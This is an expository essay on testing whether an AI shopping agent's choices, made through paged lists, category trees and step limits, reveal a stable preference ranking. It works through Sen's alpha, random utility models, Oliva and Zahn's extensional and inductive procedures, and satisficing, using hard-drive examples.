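# Whether an AI agent's choices through limited tools and interfaces reveal a stable preference

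## What it means for choices to reveal one preference

In economics, the revealed preference approach infers what people want from what they choose. If a shopper takes one product when another was available, the economist concludes that the shopper likes the chosen product at least as much as the other. Economists developed the approach for human consumers, but its mathematics doesn't require a human. Researchers now apply it to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks by searching, clicking and calling other software. How well the approach works for them depends a good deal on how an agent sees its options.

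Suppose an agent is told to buy an external hard drive. The retailer's search shows ten drives per page, so the eleventh is one click away and the twenty-first is two clicks away, an example from *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures* (Oliva and Zahn, 2018). Suppose also that the agent may take ten actions before the session ends. Real experiments have caps like this. In ABxLab, the test shop that Cherep, Ma and colleagues built to study agents (*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 2025), an episode ends when the agent puts a product in the cart or has used ten actions. The agent reads only the part of the page that is on screen, so scrolling down also uses an action.

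Suppose the agent turns one page and buys the fourteenth drive. An observer would like to infer that it prefers this drive to the others on offer, and to predict what it would buy if this one sold out. The observer may also hope to infer a stable goal that will guide the agent in other shops and other tasks. One purchase does not support any of these inferences, because it fits every ranking that puts the fourteenth drive first, the rule "take the fourth item on the second page", and an agent that stops at the first drive with two terabytes. To tell these explanations apart, the observer needs choices from several menus and a standard for judging whether those choices are consistent.

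### Menus, choice functions and rankings

A menu is the set of options available to the agent in one decision. (Older texts call this a "budget", as Border (2012) points out in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*.) A choice function specifies the one option the agent chooses from each menu. A ranking orders all the options from best to worst, without ties. A choice function is rationalizable if there is one fixed ranking under which the agent chooses the highest-ranked option from every menu.

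"Rational" is used here in a technical sense, meaning only that choices fit a consistent ranking of the options, even a strange one. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. Those choices are rationalizable, as are those of an agent that reliably buys the worst drive in the shop.

The main condition, Sen's alpha, requires that an agent that takes x from a menu also take x from every smaller menu that still contains x. Herman Chernoff introduced the condition in 1954 and Amartya Sen later named it alpha, according to Dasgupta and Pattanaik (2004), in *'Regular' Choice and the Weak Axiom of Stochastic Revealed Preference*. Its companion, gamma, requires that an option the agent chooses from each of two menus also be among its choices from the combined menu. Gamma matters mainly when the agent may name several options as equally acceptable.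 For that case, Sen proved in 1971 that alpha and gamma together are equivalent to the existence of a preference relation behind the choices, as Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) restate in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*. The relation need not be a full ranking, but it cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences.

Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, an agent that takes x from a menu containing y never takes y from a menu containing x. Paul Samuelson introduced the axiom in 1938 for consumers who face prices and have a limited income. Kenneth Arrow extended it from consumer budgets to menus in general, and showed in 1959 that it is equivalent to choosing by a complete and transitive ranking, with ties allowed.

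Dasgupta and Pattanaik note that alpha and the weak axiom are equivalent for an agent that always picks exactly one option and that the observer can test on every menu. For such an agent, alpha implies gamma. If the agent takes x from each of two menus, the option it takes from the merged menu must belong to at least one of them. By alpha, the agent also takes that option from the smaller menu, so the option must be x. But gamma does not imply alpha. An agent that takes a over b, b over c, c over a, and a when all three are on offer satisfies gamma but violates alpha, because it switches from a to c when b is removed.

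### The proof with three options

Suppose the options are three drives, a, b and c. Four menus contain more than one option: {a, b, c}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. The claim is that a ranking explains the agent's choices from these four menus exactly when alpha holds.

Suppose first that a ranking explains the agent's choices. Then whichever drive the agent takes from {a, b, c} ranks above the other two, so the agent also takes that drive from each pair that contains it, as alpha requires.

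Suppose that alpha holds, and let a be the drive the agent takes from {a, b, c}. By alpha, it also takes a from {a, b} and from {a, c}. Let b be the drive it takes from the remaining menu, {b, c}. The ranking a, b, c then matches the agent's choices on all four menus. No other ranking does, since a has to come first and b has to rank above c.

The argument extends to any finite number of options. We rank first the option the agent takes from the full menu, remove it, rank second the option it takes from the rest, and so on. For any menu, the agent chose the highest-ranked member while all the other members were still available, so alpha guarantees that it takes the same option from that menu.

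With only three options, though, the test is easy to pass. There are 24 possible patterns of choice across the four menus, and six of them match a ranking, so a quarter of all patterns pass. With four options, only one pattern in 864 passes.

For a violation, consider a traveller whom Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, describe. The traveller strikes out any resort that another resort on the menu beats on both stars and price, and then applies some more complicated rule to what is left. Say that b beats c in this way, and that the complicated rule favours a over b but c over a. From {a, b, c} the traveller strikes out c and takes a. From {a, c}, with b gone, nothing strikes out c, and the traveller takes c. Alpha fails, because removing b should not have dislodged a, and no ranking can put a both above and below c. The traveller is nonetheless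 entirely systematic. (Sen himself later argued that some violations are reasonable, which leads into a dispute over what counts as the same option.)

A violation like this also makes the order of decisions matter. When offered all three resorts at once, the traveller chooses resort a. But if the traveller is first offered only resort b, turns it down, and is then offered the other two, the traveller chooses resort c. Rubinstein and Salant remark that if economists treated the decision maker as a robot, with a choice problem as input and a chosen element as output, rationalizability would mean only that the choices do not depend on the procedure. For an AI agent, that is a fairly literal description of what the test measures.

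The proof requires observing the agent's choice from every menu. Suppose an observer offers the agent only pairs, and it takes a over b, b over c, and c over a. None of these menus contains another, so the data trivially satisfy alpha. They also satisfy the weak axiom, yet no ranking fits a cycle. Any choice from the missing menu {a, b, c} would violate alpha, because each drive loses one of its pairs. Border cautions that social scientists never have observations on all menus. With software, the main obstacle is the number of menus, since a page of ten drives yields 1,013 menus of two or more.

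Complete data also determine a unique ranking, provided that the agent understands the menu. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, drop that assumption and let an AI adviser misread the menu before it chooses. For instance, an adviser asked for an interesting paper from the economics literature may recommend one from a political science journal. Several rankings can then fit the same recommendations, so an adviser may agree with its user on every recommendation so far and still rank the options differently.

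### Agents whose answers vary between runs

An agent run three times on the same menu may buy three different drives. Border raises the same problem for people, asking whether a diner who has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday gives us three observations of one choice or one observation of a weekly plan. Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so the natural approach is to treat the runs as repeated draws and record how often the agent takes each option from each menu.

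The random utility model lets an agent's ranking vary between runs instead of staying fixed. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) uses a formal definition in which each possible ranking has a fixed probability. On every run, the agent draws a ranking and chooses the menu option that ranks highest in it. The probability of choosing x from a menu is then the total probability of the rankings that put x above every other option on that menu.

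Alpha's counterpart is regularity: adding an option to a menu never makes another option more likely to be chosen. For an agent that never varies, Dasgupta and Pattanaik note, regularity simply is alpha. A numerical example in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) breaks it:

- From {a, b} the agent takes a in 45% of runs.
- From {a, b, c} it takes a in 55% of runs.

No random utility model can produce these numbers. Every ranking that puts a first among the three options also puts a above b, so a would have to be chosen over b at least 55% of the time when only those two are offered.

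Regularity is the only condition to check when there are three options, but with four or more there are others. For example, adding an option z can lower the probability of choosing x, but the drop cannot be larger when another option y is already on the menu, because y can only reduce the number of rankings in which x comes first. The full list of conditions is called the Block–Marschak inequalities. Block and Marschak showed around 1960 that every random utility model satisfies them, and Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are also sufficient when the observer knows the choice probabilities for all menus. Computation used to be a serious obstacle, since even ten options have more than 3.6 million rankings. Chang and colleagues cut the time for one test with 25 options from 57 hours to about 25 minutes.

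An agent can satisfy the random utility model without having a stable preference. For example, an agent that picks uniformly at random from every menu satisfies the model, with equal probability on all rankings. A stable preference also requires the probability to be concentrated on one ranking or a few similar ones.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses "random utility model" in a narrower sense, where every option has one underlying score and independent noise disturbs the comparison. This is closer to the idea of a single preference with occasional slips, and it has stricter consequences. If the agent usually takes a over b and b over c, it must take a over c at least as often as it does either of those. The general model doesn't require this. If the rankings abc, bca and cab each occur a third of the time, the agent takes a over b, b over c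 and c over a, each in two runs out of three, so a dataset can fail the narrow test and still pass the general one.

### What an agent can choose, and how it can get there

The discussion so far takes the menu as given. Oliva and Zahn distinguish two kinds of limits, both present in the hard-drive case. Budgets and prices restrict what an agent can choose, while the environment restricts how it can choose. A price ceiling of $100 removes the more expensive drives from the menu, and a rule against buying from unknown sellers removes the drives those sellers offer. Alpha applies directly to limits on what the agent can choose. If the ceiling drops to $80, an agent with a fixed ranking buys the same drive as long as it is still affordable.

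Pages, scrolling, tool calls and context length (the amount of text that a model can take in at once) restrict how the agent reaches its options. A drive on page three is still for sale, but the agent needs two clicks to reach it, and by then the first page may have dropped out of its context. A cap on actions can both remove options and make the remaining ones harder to compare. With a cap of ten actions and ten drives per page, an agent that clicks through page by page and can buy straight from the results reaches page ten with its ninth action and buys with its tenth. It can't buy the hundred-and-first drive. It can buy any one of the first hundred, but the cap rules out most of the comparisons between them. If scrolling also uses up actions, the agent reaches fewer drives.

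Classical theory leaves out limits on how an agent can choose because a choice function takes only a set as input, and a set has no order. The list "a, then b" and the list "b, then a" are the same menu. In *Choice and Market Design*, Alva and Doğan (2021) start with a general model in which choice may depend on the whole state of the environment, then simplify it to a "pure choice model" for cases where the environment matters only through the set of available options. *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* (2021) notes that under this simplification, information about presentation does not and cannot play any role. The simplification was sensible for Samuelson's consumer, who faces prices and an income, but for an agent with ten actions it assumes away much of what the observer needs to know.

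The omission can hide a consistent rule or suggest a preference that doesn't exist. An agent might always buy the first drive on the list. If the shop reshuffles its results between visits, the agent may take a from {a, b, c} and b from {a, b}, and the observer records a violation of alpha even though the agent followed the same rule both times. If the shop lists drives alphabetically, the agent passes every test, and the observer concludes that it prefers drives whose names come early in the alphabet. Rubinstein and Salant make the same point with a decision maker who chooses between two candidates only by the position of their files in an alphabetical pile.

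Some ways of browsing avoid this problem, and Oliva and Zahn have worked out which page-by-page procedures are still equivalent to maximising a fixed ranking. For a given agent, the questions are whether alpha, or regularity if its answers vary, holds across the menus and layouts it meets, and if not, whether the cause is the agent's preferences or how it reached its options.

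## Choosing from lists, pages and category trees

Oliva and Zahn needed an exact description of what the agent browses before they could work out which ways of browsing are equivalent to maximising a ranking. They took their method from computer science. A few rules can generate every search result that a shop could show, just as a few rules generate every valid sentence of a programming language. They set out the idea in a 2018 working paper and published a reworked version, *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems*, in the journal *Games* in 2021. The 2021 article has the cleaner theorem. The 2018 paper also has a weaker test for an observer who can't see how the shop arranged the options.

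### How rules build a layout

The way a shop lays out a menu is the menu's representation, or layout for short. Three rules are enough for the hard-drive shop:

- An item is any single option.
- A page consists of ten items.
- A list of results is either one page, or one page followed by a list of results.

The third rule refers to itself, so it covers any number of pages. Other shops need different rules. If a shop shows one product at a time, its list is either a single item or an item followed by a shorter list. A category tree is either a single item or a branch leading to two or more smaller trees, depending on how many categories the shop has.

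The rules also determine what the agent can reach from its current position. In the one-at-a-time list, the first item is in direct view, and the rest of the list is a part the agent has yet to open. At a branch of the category tree, no item is in direct view, and the parts are the smaller trees. A two-page search result has two parts, the first page and the remainder. Once the agent is on a page, all ten items are in direct view.

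To recover the menu from a layout, we collect the items in direct view, add the menus of all the parts, and ignore order and repetition. The lists "1, 2, 2" and "2, 1" therefore have the same menu, {1, 2}. A page with ten copies of one drive is also a valid layout, and its menu has a single option. The proof of the theorem uses the fact that such layouts are allowed.

A procedure takes any layout and returns one option from its menu. It needs one instruction for each way of building a layout. For example, "take the left-most item" needs two instructions for a category tree. If the tree is a single item, the procedure returns that item. Otherwise, it repeats the same steps on the left-hand subtree. Because the procedure can repeat on smaller and smaller subtrees, these two instructions are enough for a category tree of any size.

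### Extensional and inductive procedures

Write P(L) for the option that procedure P takes from layout L. The theorem uses two conditions:

- P is extensional if P(K) = P(L) whenever the layouts K and L have the same menu.
- P is inductive if, for every layout L, P(L) is either in direct view or equal to P(K) for some part K of L.

If a search returns drives a and b on page one and c and d on page two, the shop could have arranged the four drives in 24 ways. An extensional agent chooses the same drive in every arrangement. A different choice in just two arrangements is enough to show that an agent isn't extensional, but confirming that it is would require testing all of them. Twenty drives on two full pages have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

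Suppose the agent takes drive c from the two pages. Because c is on page two, the inductive condition requires the agent to take c from page two alone as well. If it would take d there, the condition fails, because c isn't its choice from either page. The condition allows the agent to end up with either page's winner. It also places no limit on what the agent takes from a single page, because everything there is in direct view. *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* gives the example of a diner who first decides on fish and then on sea bass, and so chooses from the whole menu by choosing from one part of it.

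An agent's choice procedure can be extensional without being inductive. The traveller who strikes out inferior resorts before choosing is extensional, because only the set of resorts matters to the rule. But suppose resort b is on page one and resorts a and c are on page two. The traveller would take b from page one and c from page two, which eliminates a, yet would take a from the whole result, so the procedure is not inductive. Oliva and Zahn describe another case, an agent that takes a familiar default whenever the menu is large and looks for the best option whenever it is small. Offered twenty drives, it may buy the familiar one on page one, although it would have bought a better drive if the shop had offered only the drives on that page.

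### Why the two conditions amount to a ranking

*On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* proves that a procedure is rationalizable if and only if it is extensional and inductive.

In one direction, if the agent always takes the highest-ranked option on the menu, the layout makes no difference to its choice, so the procedure is extensional. The procedure is also inductive, because if the highest-ranked option is not in direct view, it is the best option in some part of the layout, and the agent would take it from that part alone.

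For the other direction, suppose P is extensional and inductive. Its choice then depends only on the menu, so P defines a choice function. It is enough to show that this function satisfies alpha.

Suppose P takes x from a menu, and we want to remove another option, y. We can arrange the menu as a one-at-a-time list with y first. Since P is extensional, it still takes x from this list. Since P is inductive, x must be either in direct view or P's choice from the rest of the list. Only y is in direct view, so P must take x from the rest of the list, which contains the original menu without y. We can repeat this step to remove other options one at a time.

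For instance, suppose the agent takes c from {a, b, c, d}, and we want to know what it takes from {b, c}. If the drives are listed in the order a, d, b, c, the agent still takes c. It also takes c after a is removed from the front of the list, and again after d is removed, which leaves only b and c. The same method works for any smaller menu that contains c, so the agent's choices satisfy alpha, and the ranking follows as before.

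The argument also applies to other layouts, with small changes. In a category tree, the tester puts y on one side of a branch and everything else on the other. With ten-item pages, the tester fills the first page with ten copies of y, or with ten different options if ten options have to be removed. No real shop would show ten copies of one drive, but a tester who builds the shop can, or can allow pages with fewer than ten items so that copies aren't needed.

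In each step, extensionality permits the rearrangement and the inductive condition permits the removal. But the removal requires a layout with parts. If an agent only sees a single page, every procedure is inductive, and the theorem can't show that the agent's choices satisfy alpha. The traveller would meet both conditions on a one-page menu and still violate alpha, so the observer has to vary the menu and test alpha directly.

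The theorem also covers layouts that a given shop may never produce. If an agent always sees its options in one fixed order, we cannot tell from its choices whether it is extensional. And if that order follows a known rule, such as price, even a very simple procedure can make choices that match a ranking.

### Maximising, satisficing and taking the first item

At each level of the layout, a maximising agent compares the items shown directly with the winners from the parts below. It meets both conditions. It may search one branch to the bottom before opening the next, or go level by level. If its ranking has no ties, it chooses the same drive either way, although the amount of work can differ a lot.

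Satisficing, an idea from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, means taking the first option that is good enough. In Oliva and Zahn's version, the agent has a score for each option and a threshold. It takes the first item in the list that reaches the threshold, or the last item if none does. Suppose the agent wants a drive with at least two terabytes. If page one has any, the agent takes the first one there, as it would if page one were the whole shop. If page one has none, it chooses as it would from the remaining pages alone. The procedure is therefore inductive. But when two drives have enough capacity, the agent takes whichever comes first, so swapping them changes the purchase. Satisficing is therefore not extensional, and no single ranking explains the agent's choices across all layouts.

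An agent that always takes the first item is also inductive, though not extensional. On a one-at-a-time list, the first item is in direct view. On a paged result, it is the item the agent would take from page one alone.

The two agents fail the same condition, but their choices depend on the drives to different degrees. The satisficer never buys a one-terabyte drive when a two-terabyte drive is on the menu, however the shop arranges its pages, while the other agent buys whatever the shop puts first.

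A small change to a position rule can change whether it meets the inductive condition. The rule "take the second item" fails when a list shows one item at a time. From x, y, z the agent takes y, which is neither the item in view (x) nor its choice from the rest of the list (z). When results appear in full pages, the same rule passes, because the second item on page one is also the agent's choice from page one alone. Whether the condition holds depends on both the procedure and the type of layout, so an observer who mistakes a paged shop for a continuous list may reach the wrong verdict about the agent.

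*On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* gives the example of an agent that searches a category tree by opening the larger of two branches until few enough options remain to compare, then takes the best of those. Suppose the agent can compare eight drives at once, and a shop has six portable drives and four desktop drives, the best of which is a desktop model. The agent opens the portable category and buys the best drive there, missing the best one in the shop. If the shop refiles three portable drives as desktop drives, the agent opens the desktop category instead and finds the best one. The purchase changes because the shop edited its categories, even though the agent's procedure is inductive throughout and its ranking of the drives stays the same.

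### When the split into pages decides the winner

Satisficing is not extensional because the agent stops at the first acceptable option. An agent that inspects every drive can also choose non-extensionally if its preferences are cyclic.

Suppose that the agent prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, and prefers all three to d. It meets the four drives on two pages, picks a winner on each page, and then compares the two winners. There are three ways to split the drives into pairs:

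| One page | Other page | Page winners | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | c, d | a and c | c |
| a, c | b, d | c and b | b |
| a, d | b, c | a and b | a |

The outcome here depends only on how the drives are split between pages, not on the order of the pages or the order within each page. A shop that controls the split can therefore sell a, b or c, but never d. Drive c wins in the first row because b, the only drive that beats it, has already lost to a on the other page.

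The procedure is inductive, since the final choice is always one of the page winners. If the preferences formed a proper ranking, the same page-by-page method would yield the same drive in all three rows. The circular preferences therefore cause the results to differ, and paging determines which drive is chosen.

If the shop shuffles its results at random, the agent buys a, b and c a third of the time each. It never buys b when offered only a and b, so adding c and d raises b's share from zero to a third, which violates regularity. If the shop instead always keeps the first split, the agent chooses c from all four drives but b from {b, c}, which violates alpha. An observer who varies the menu can therefore detect the agent's inconsistency whether or not the shop shuffles.

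A shuffle test alone would not distinguish this agent from a satisficer, since both change their choice when the layout changes. Showing the drives in pairs does distinguish them. When a and b are on one page, the circular agent takes a in either order, whereas a satisficer that finds both drives acceptable takes whichever comes first.

Oliva and Zahn use cyclic preferences to show that an option chosen from a category tree can lose when another copy of it replaces a rival. In their example, the agent prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Two branches hold x, and the third holds y and z. In the third branch y beats z, but x then beats y, so the agent chooses x. If another copy of x replaces y, z beats x in the third branch and then beats the copies of x from the other two, so the agent chooses z.

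### Path independence, partition independence and frames

The inductive condition descends from path independence, which Plott (1973) studied in social choice theory, the theory of collective decisions. An agent that picks one option satisfies path independence if splitting a menu into two parts, choosing from each, and then choosing between the two winners gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu. In symbols, C(A ∪ B) = C({C(A), C(B)}), where C is the choice function.

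Path independence requires the final choice to be the one the agent would make between the two winners. The inductive condition is weaker, requiring only that the final choice be one of the winners, but it is enough when combined with extensionality.

Path independence is also a condition on choices, so an observer checks it by watching the agent. The inductive condition applies to the description of the agent's procedure. *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* points out that if someone can write down this procedure, they can check rationalizability before the agent has made a single choice. The article recommends this for software that buys things on people's behalf. The advantage is only partial for an agent built on a language model. An engineer can read the browsing loop in the code and see that it keeps one winner per page, but the comparison on each page happens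 inside the model, so the observer still has to check that part by watching choices.

Rubinstein and Salant (2006) applied Plott's idea to lists instead of sets in *A model of choice from lists*. Their partition independence condition requires that if an agent cuts a list at any point, chooses from each piece, and then chooses between the winners in their original order, the result is the same as its choice from the whole list. They prove that this holds exactly when deleting an unchosen item from a list never changes the choice, a condition much like alpha.

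Partition independence is stronger than the inductive condition because it allows a cut anywhere in the list, while a paged layout can be divided only between pages. For example, the circular agent chooses c from the list a, b, c, d when each page shows two drives. If the list is instead cut after a, the agent chooses b from the remaining drives b, c and d, and then chooses a over b, so its final choice changes from c to a.

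Rubinstein and Salant prove that an agent satisfies partition independence exactly when it ranks the options, with ties allowed, and breaks ties by position. Within each group of tied options, it must always take the first or always take the last. An employer who grades all candidates and hires the first interviewed among those with the top grade meets this condition. The satisficer does too, with two tied groups, because it takes the first good-enough drive or, if there is none, the last drive on the list. An agent that always takes the first item also meets the condition, with every option tied.

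The proof shows how an observer can find the ranking by offering the agent each pair of options, a and b, in both orders. If the agent takes a both times, a ranks above b. If it takes whichever comes first, or whichever comes last, the two are tied, and the observer also learns how the agent breaks the tie. Ten options require 90 of these two-item lists. If partition independence holds, those 90 choices determine what the agent takes from each of the roughly 9.9 million lists that ten options can form. Otherwise, the observer can't reliably infer from them what the agent would take from a longer list.

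An agent that goes down a list and keeps the best item so far can easily make a final choice that depends on an option it rejected. This can happen if the agent gives the item it is holding a bonus. Suppose the bonus is 1.5 points and the agent sees drives worth 1, 2 and 3 points, in that order. It keeps the first drive over the second, because 2 is less than 2.5, then switches to the third, because 3 is more than 2.5. If the first drive is removed from the list, the agent starts with the drive worth 2 and keeps it over the drive worth 3, because 3 is less than 3.5.

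A version of the result also applies when an observer records only how often the agent takes each option. Suppose the shop lists its products in random order, and the agent always makes the same choice from any given list. Rubinstein and Salant show that partition independence holds if and only if the choice frequencies satisfy regularity for every possible distribution of list orders. The result assumes that the random order doesn't depend on which products are on the menu. A search engine breaks that assumption if it re-ranks the remaining drives whenever one sells out, and a violation of regularity might then come from the search engine rather than the agent.

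The same paper reports a small survey that suggests how regularity can fail. The researchers asked 131 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine editing a law journal, with seven papers to choose from and time to read three. About 79% would read the first paper and only 14% the fifth, while 19% picked the first, the middle and the last. If people sample longer lists in the same way, extending the list to nine would put the fifth paper in the middle and make it more likely to be read, and so to be chosen. This is a conjecture, because no student in the survey saw a list of nine.

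Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, extended the approach beyond lists. They treat the agent's choice as a function of a menu A and a frame f. A frame is anything observable that affects the choice but is irrelevant to the merits of the options, such as the order of the list, a default option, the number of advertisements for each product, or a deadline.

Frames cover things that no grammar of pages describes, but a frame is a single label for the whole menu. It has no parts, so an inductive condition cannot apply to it. Salant and Rubinstein also set aside cases in which the extra information, such as the layout, is relevant to a rational choice, whereas *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* emphasizes them. For example, if a shop lists mattresses from hard to soft, a customer who wants the hardest one can sensibly take the first.

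### A weaker test when the arrangement is unknown

An observer may know that a shop shows its drives as a list without knowing the order in which the agent saw them. For this case, the 2018 paper replaces the single choice from each menu with the set of all options that the agent would take under at least one layout of the menu. For example, if an agent takes x from {x, y, z} when x is first or last in the list, and takes y when x is in the middle, its set for this menu is {x, y}.

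The test is whether a ranking with ties explains these sets, so that each set contains exactly the top-ranked options on its menu. Oliva and Zahn prove that such a ranking exists if and only if the agent satisfies two conditions:

- Extended alpha: if the agent takes x from some layout of a menu, then every smaller menu that contains x has some layout from which the agent takes x.
- Extended gamma-plus: if the agent takes x from some layout of menu A, takes y from some layout of menu B, and y is also on menu A, then it takes x from some layout of the combined menu.

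Extended gamma-plus is meant to make the ranking transitive. If the agent takes x from a menu A that includes y, x counts as at least as good as everything in A, including y. If it also takes y from a menu B, y counts as at least as good as everything in B. Then x should be at least as good as everything on both menus, so the agent should choose x under some layout of the combined menu.

Extended alpha can hold even when no ranking with ties fits the choices. Salant and Rubinstein describe a decision maker who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. Across the two moods, this person chooses both options from any pair, but only high and low from the full menu of high, middle and low. No ranking with ties allows this, because middle ties with each of the others in pairs and so should also be chosen when all three are present. Within each mood, the choices fit a ranking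 perfectly.

The satisficer fails the original test but passes this one, because its choices fit a ranking with all good-enough drives tied at the top and all the others tied below them. The circular agent still fails because it takes b from some layouts of the four drives but from no layout of {a, b}, which violates extended alpha.

The agent that always takes the first item also passes the test. The shop can put any drive first, so any drive on a menu could be the one the agent chooses. The ranking that fits puts all drives level, so by this test the agent is indifferent among everything in the shop. The same is true for any rule based only on position. Oliva and Zahn accept that such a ranking seems to have no economic meaning unless one also knows how the shop orders its products.

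Calling the satisficer indifferent is also misleading, because its score for a four-terabyte drive may be much higher than its score for a two-terabyte drive even though both clear the threshold. As Salant and Rubinstein note, someone ordering the list to benefit such a decision maker would put the better options first. A tie in this test means that the layout can determine which option the agent picks, but the agent, or the person it shops for, may still have a stake in the result.

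In another of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, the observer can't tell from the sets what an agent prefers and what it merely notices first. The agent looks at options in a fixed order of attention, considers only the first few, and picks the best of those. The observer doesn't know how many options the agent considers on any occasion. The sets then show that a is above b only if a is both better than b and earlier in the order of attention. If the two orderings were swapped, so that the agent noticed options in the old order of preference and preferred them in the old order of attention, the sets would be exactly the same.

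It is also harder to show conclusively that an agent fails the weaker test. An observer can refute extensionality with two layouts, but refuting extended alpha requires showing that no layout of the smaller menu leads to x, and even a list of ten drives has millions of possible orders. An observer who can see or set the layout has little reason to discard that information. If the agent is extensional, each set has one member and the extended conditions reduce to the ordinary ones.

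### What the framework takes for granted

Oliva and Zahn assume throughout that the observer knows whether the agent faces a list, pages or a tree. They need this because the type of layout determines the parts that the inductive condition is about. If the shop silently hides some sellers' drives from the agent, the observer has the wrong menu too, which is a harder problem.

Oliva and Zahn also assume that the agent works with the layout as given, which they call a simplification. Someone reading a list might regroup it mentally before choosing. An AI agent can do this by copying three pages of results into a file and sorting them by price. Its procedure then operates on the sorted file, and the page boundaries no longer matter. They suggest treating the regrouping as one more step in the procedure, which works if the observer knows about it. They add that an outsider can hardly describe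 what happens inside a person's head. An AI agent's tool calls may leave a log, but regrouping inside the model leaves none.

The basic theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each option is, and that every procedure ends with exactly one option from the menu, the same one each time it meets the same layout. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that leaves the shop without buying, or one that buys different drives on repeated runs. *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* sketches how to let a procedure return a probability distribution, a decision not to buy, or a record of the items inspected, but it doesn't prove a version of the theorem for any of these.

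## Sorted lists, step limits and small memories

The theorem on extensional and inductive procedures assumes that the agent could meet any arrangement of the options, but real shops use far fewer. A shop that sorts by price shows each menu in a single order, and an agent with a step limit may never reach the end of the list. In such a shop, an agent with a stable ranking can violate alpha, and an observer can infer the wrong ranking from the choices of an agent that satisfies it. Both problems can arise with just three drives, A, B and C, always listed in that order.

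### A stable ranking that violates alpha

Suppose the agent ranks drive C over B and B over A. The shop shows one drive at a time, and the agent may inspect only two before it must buy one of them. When all three are on offer, it inspects A and B and buys B. If A sells out, it inspects B and C and buys C. This violates alpha, because an agent that buys B from all three drives should still buy B once A is gone.

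The outcome depends on the step limit:

| Drives the agent may inspect | From {A, B, C} | From {A, B} | From {A, C} | From {B, C} | Ranking that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | B | A, B, C |
| 2 | B | B | C | C | none |
| 3 | C | B | C | C | C, B, A |

With a limit of one, the agent has to buy whatever comes first. Its choices satisfy alpha, but the ranking that fits them is the reverse of the agent's own. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person whose choices consistently minimise their happiness, perhaps because of some mental problem, and point out that these choices fit a ranking too. Here a limit of one and a list sorted from worst to best produce the same pattern in an agent with no such problem.

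If a shop lists its drives in a fixed order and the limit is two or more, the agent satisfies alpha on all menus only if the limit never keeps it from the best drive on a menu. Suppose the limit is k, and the shop lists k worse drives ahead of some drive y. We can offer the agent just those k drives followed by y. It never reaches y, so it takes the best of the k. If we then remove one of the drives it rejected, it reaches y and takes it, which violates alpha. If no drive has k worse drives ahead of it, the best drive on any menu is among the first k, and the agent always finds it.

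Page limits have the same effect. Suppose the agent can open only two pages of ten drives each and buy any drive it has seen, and the best drive in the shop is number 21. The agent buys one of the first twenty. If any of the other nineteen sells out, drive 21 moves up to page two and the agent buys it instead.

### Counting the remaining steps

The step-limited procedure isn't inductive either. From the list A, B, C, where only A is in direct view, the agent chooses B. If the list were just B, C, it would inspect both drives and take C. Its choice from the full list is therefore neither the drive in view nor the one it would choose from the rest.

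The condition fails because it compares two different situations. An agent that starts with the list B, C has two inspections, but an agent that arrives there after looking at A has only one left. We can fix this by making the number of remaining inspections part of the problem. Write P(L, k) for the agent's choice from list L with k inspections left:

- If k is 1, or if L has only one item, P(L, k) is the first item of L.
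- Otherwise, P(L, k) is the better of the first item and P(R, k − 1), where R is the rest of the list.

An agent has two inspections and the list A, B, C. It compares A with what it would choose from B and C with one inspection left. That choice is B, so the agent takes B. The procedure is now inductive, because it always returns either the item in view or its own choice from the remaining problem.

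It still isn't extensional if the menu includes everything the shop lists. From the list B, C the agent takes C with two inspections and B with one, although the drives are the same. But one could object that a drive the agent can't reach was never on its menu. If we count only the drives within reach, the list A, B, C with two inspections has the menu {A, B}. The ranking C, B, A then explains all the agent's choices, since it takes the highest-ranked drive from every menu.

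This solution works only if the observer knows the limit and the limit comes from outside the agent. If the observer instead defined the menu as whatever the agent inspected, an agent that always buys the first drive without looking further would have a menu of one drive every time. Any ranking of the drives would then fit its choices.

### Why shuffling the list does not help

Suppose a tester shuffles the drives before each run to average out the effect of list order. With a limit of two, the agent sees each pair from {A, B, C} in a third of the runs. It takes B when it sees A and B, and C when it sees either of the other pairs, so it takes B in a third of the runs and C in the rest. From {B, C} it sees both drives and never takes B.

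Adding A to the menu therefore raises B's share from zero to a third. This violates regularity, so no random utility model fits the choices, even though the agent's ranking stays the same and only the set of drives it sees varies between runs.

The violation can be large in longer lists too. An agent that may inspect three of ten shuffled drives takes the second-best in about 23% of runs, but it never does so when the shop offers only the best three.

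The step-limited agent violates partition independence. It takes B from the list A, B, C, but if we cut the list after A, it takes A from the first piece and C from the second, and then takes C over A. Rubinstein and Salant's result about random list orders therefore implies that regularity had to fail for some distribution of orders.

### A satisficer that satisfies alpha

Now suppose the agent has no step limit but satisfices. Drives A and C are good enough, B is not, and the agent scores C higher than A. The shop again lists them in the order A, B, C.

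The agent takes A from every menu that contains A, and it takes C from {B, C}. These choices satisfy alpha, and the ranking A, C, B fits them. The observer wrongly concludes that the agent prefers A to C. The agent never reaches C when A is available.

The inferred ranking will predict every purchase correctly as long as the shop lists the drives in the same order. It fails when the shop lists C first, or when someone uses it to decide which drive would serve the agent's user better.

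A satisficer takes the first good-enough option on a menu, or the last option if none is good enough. In any shop that lists its options in a fixed order, these choices match a ranking. The ranking places every good-enough option above all the others, orders the good-enough options from first to last in the list, and orders the rest from last to first. The satisficer always takes the option on the menu that ranks highest.

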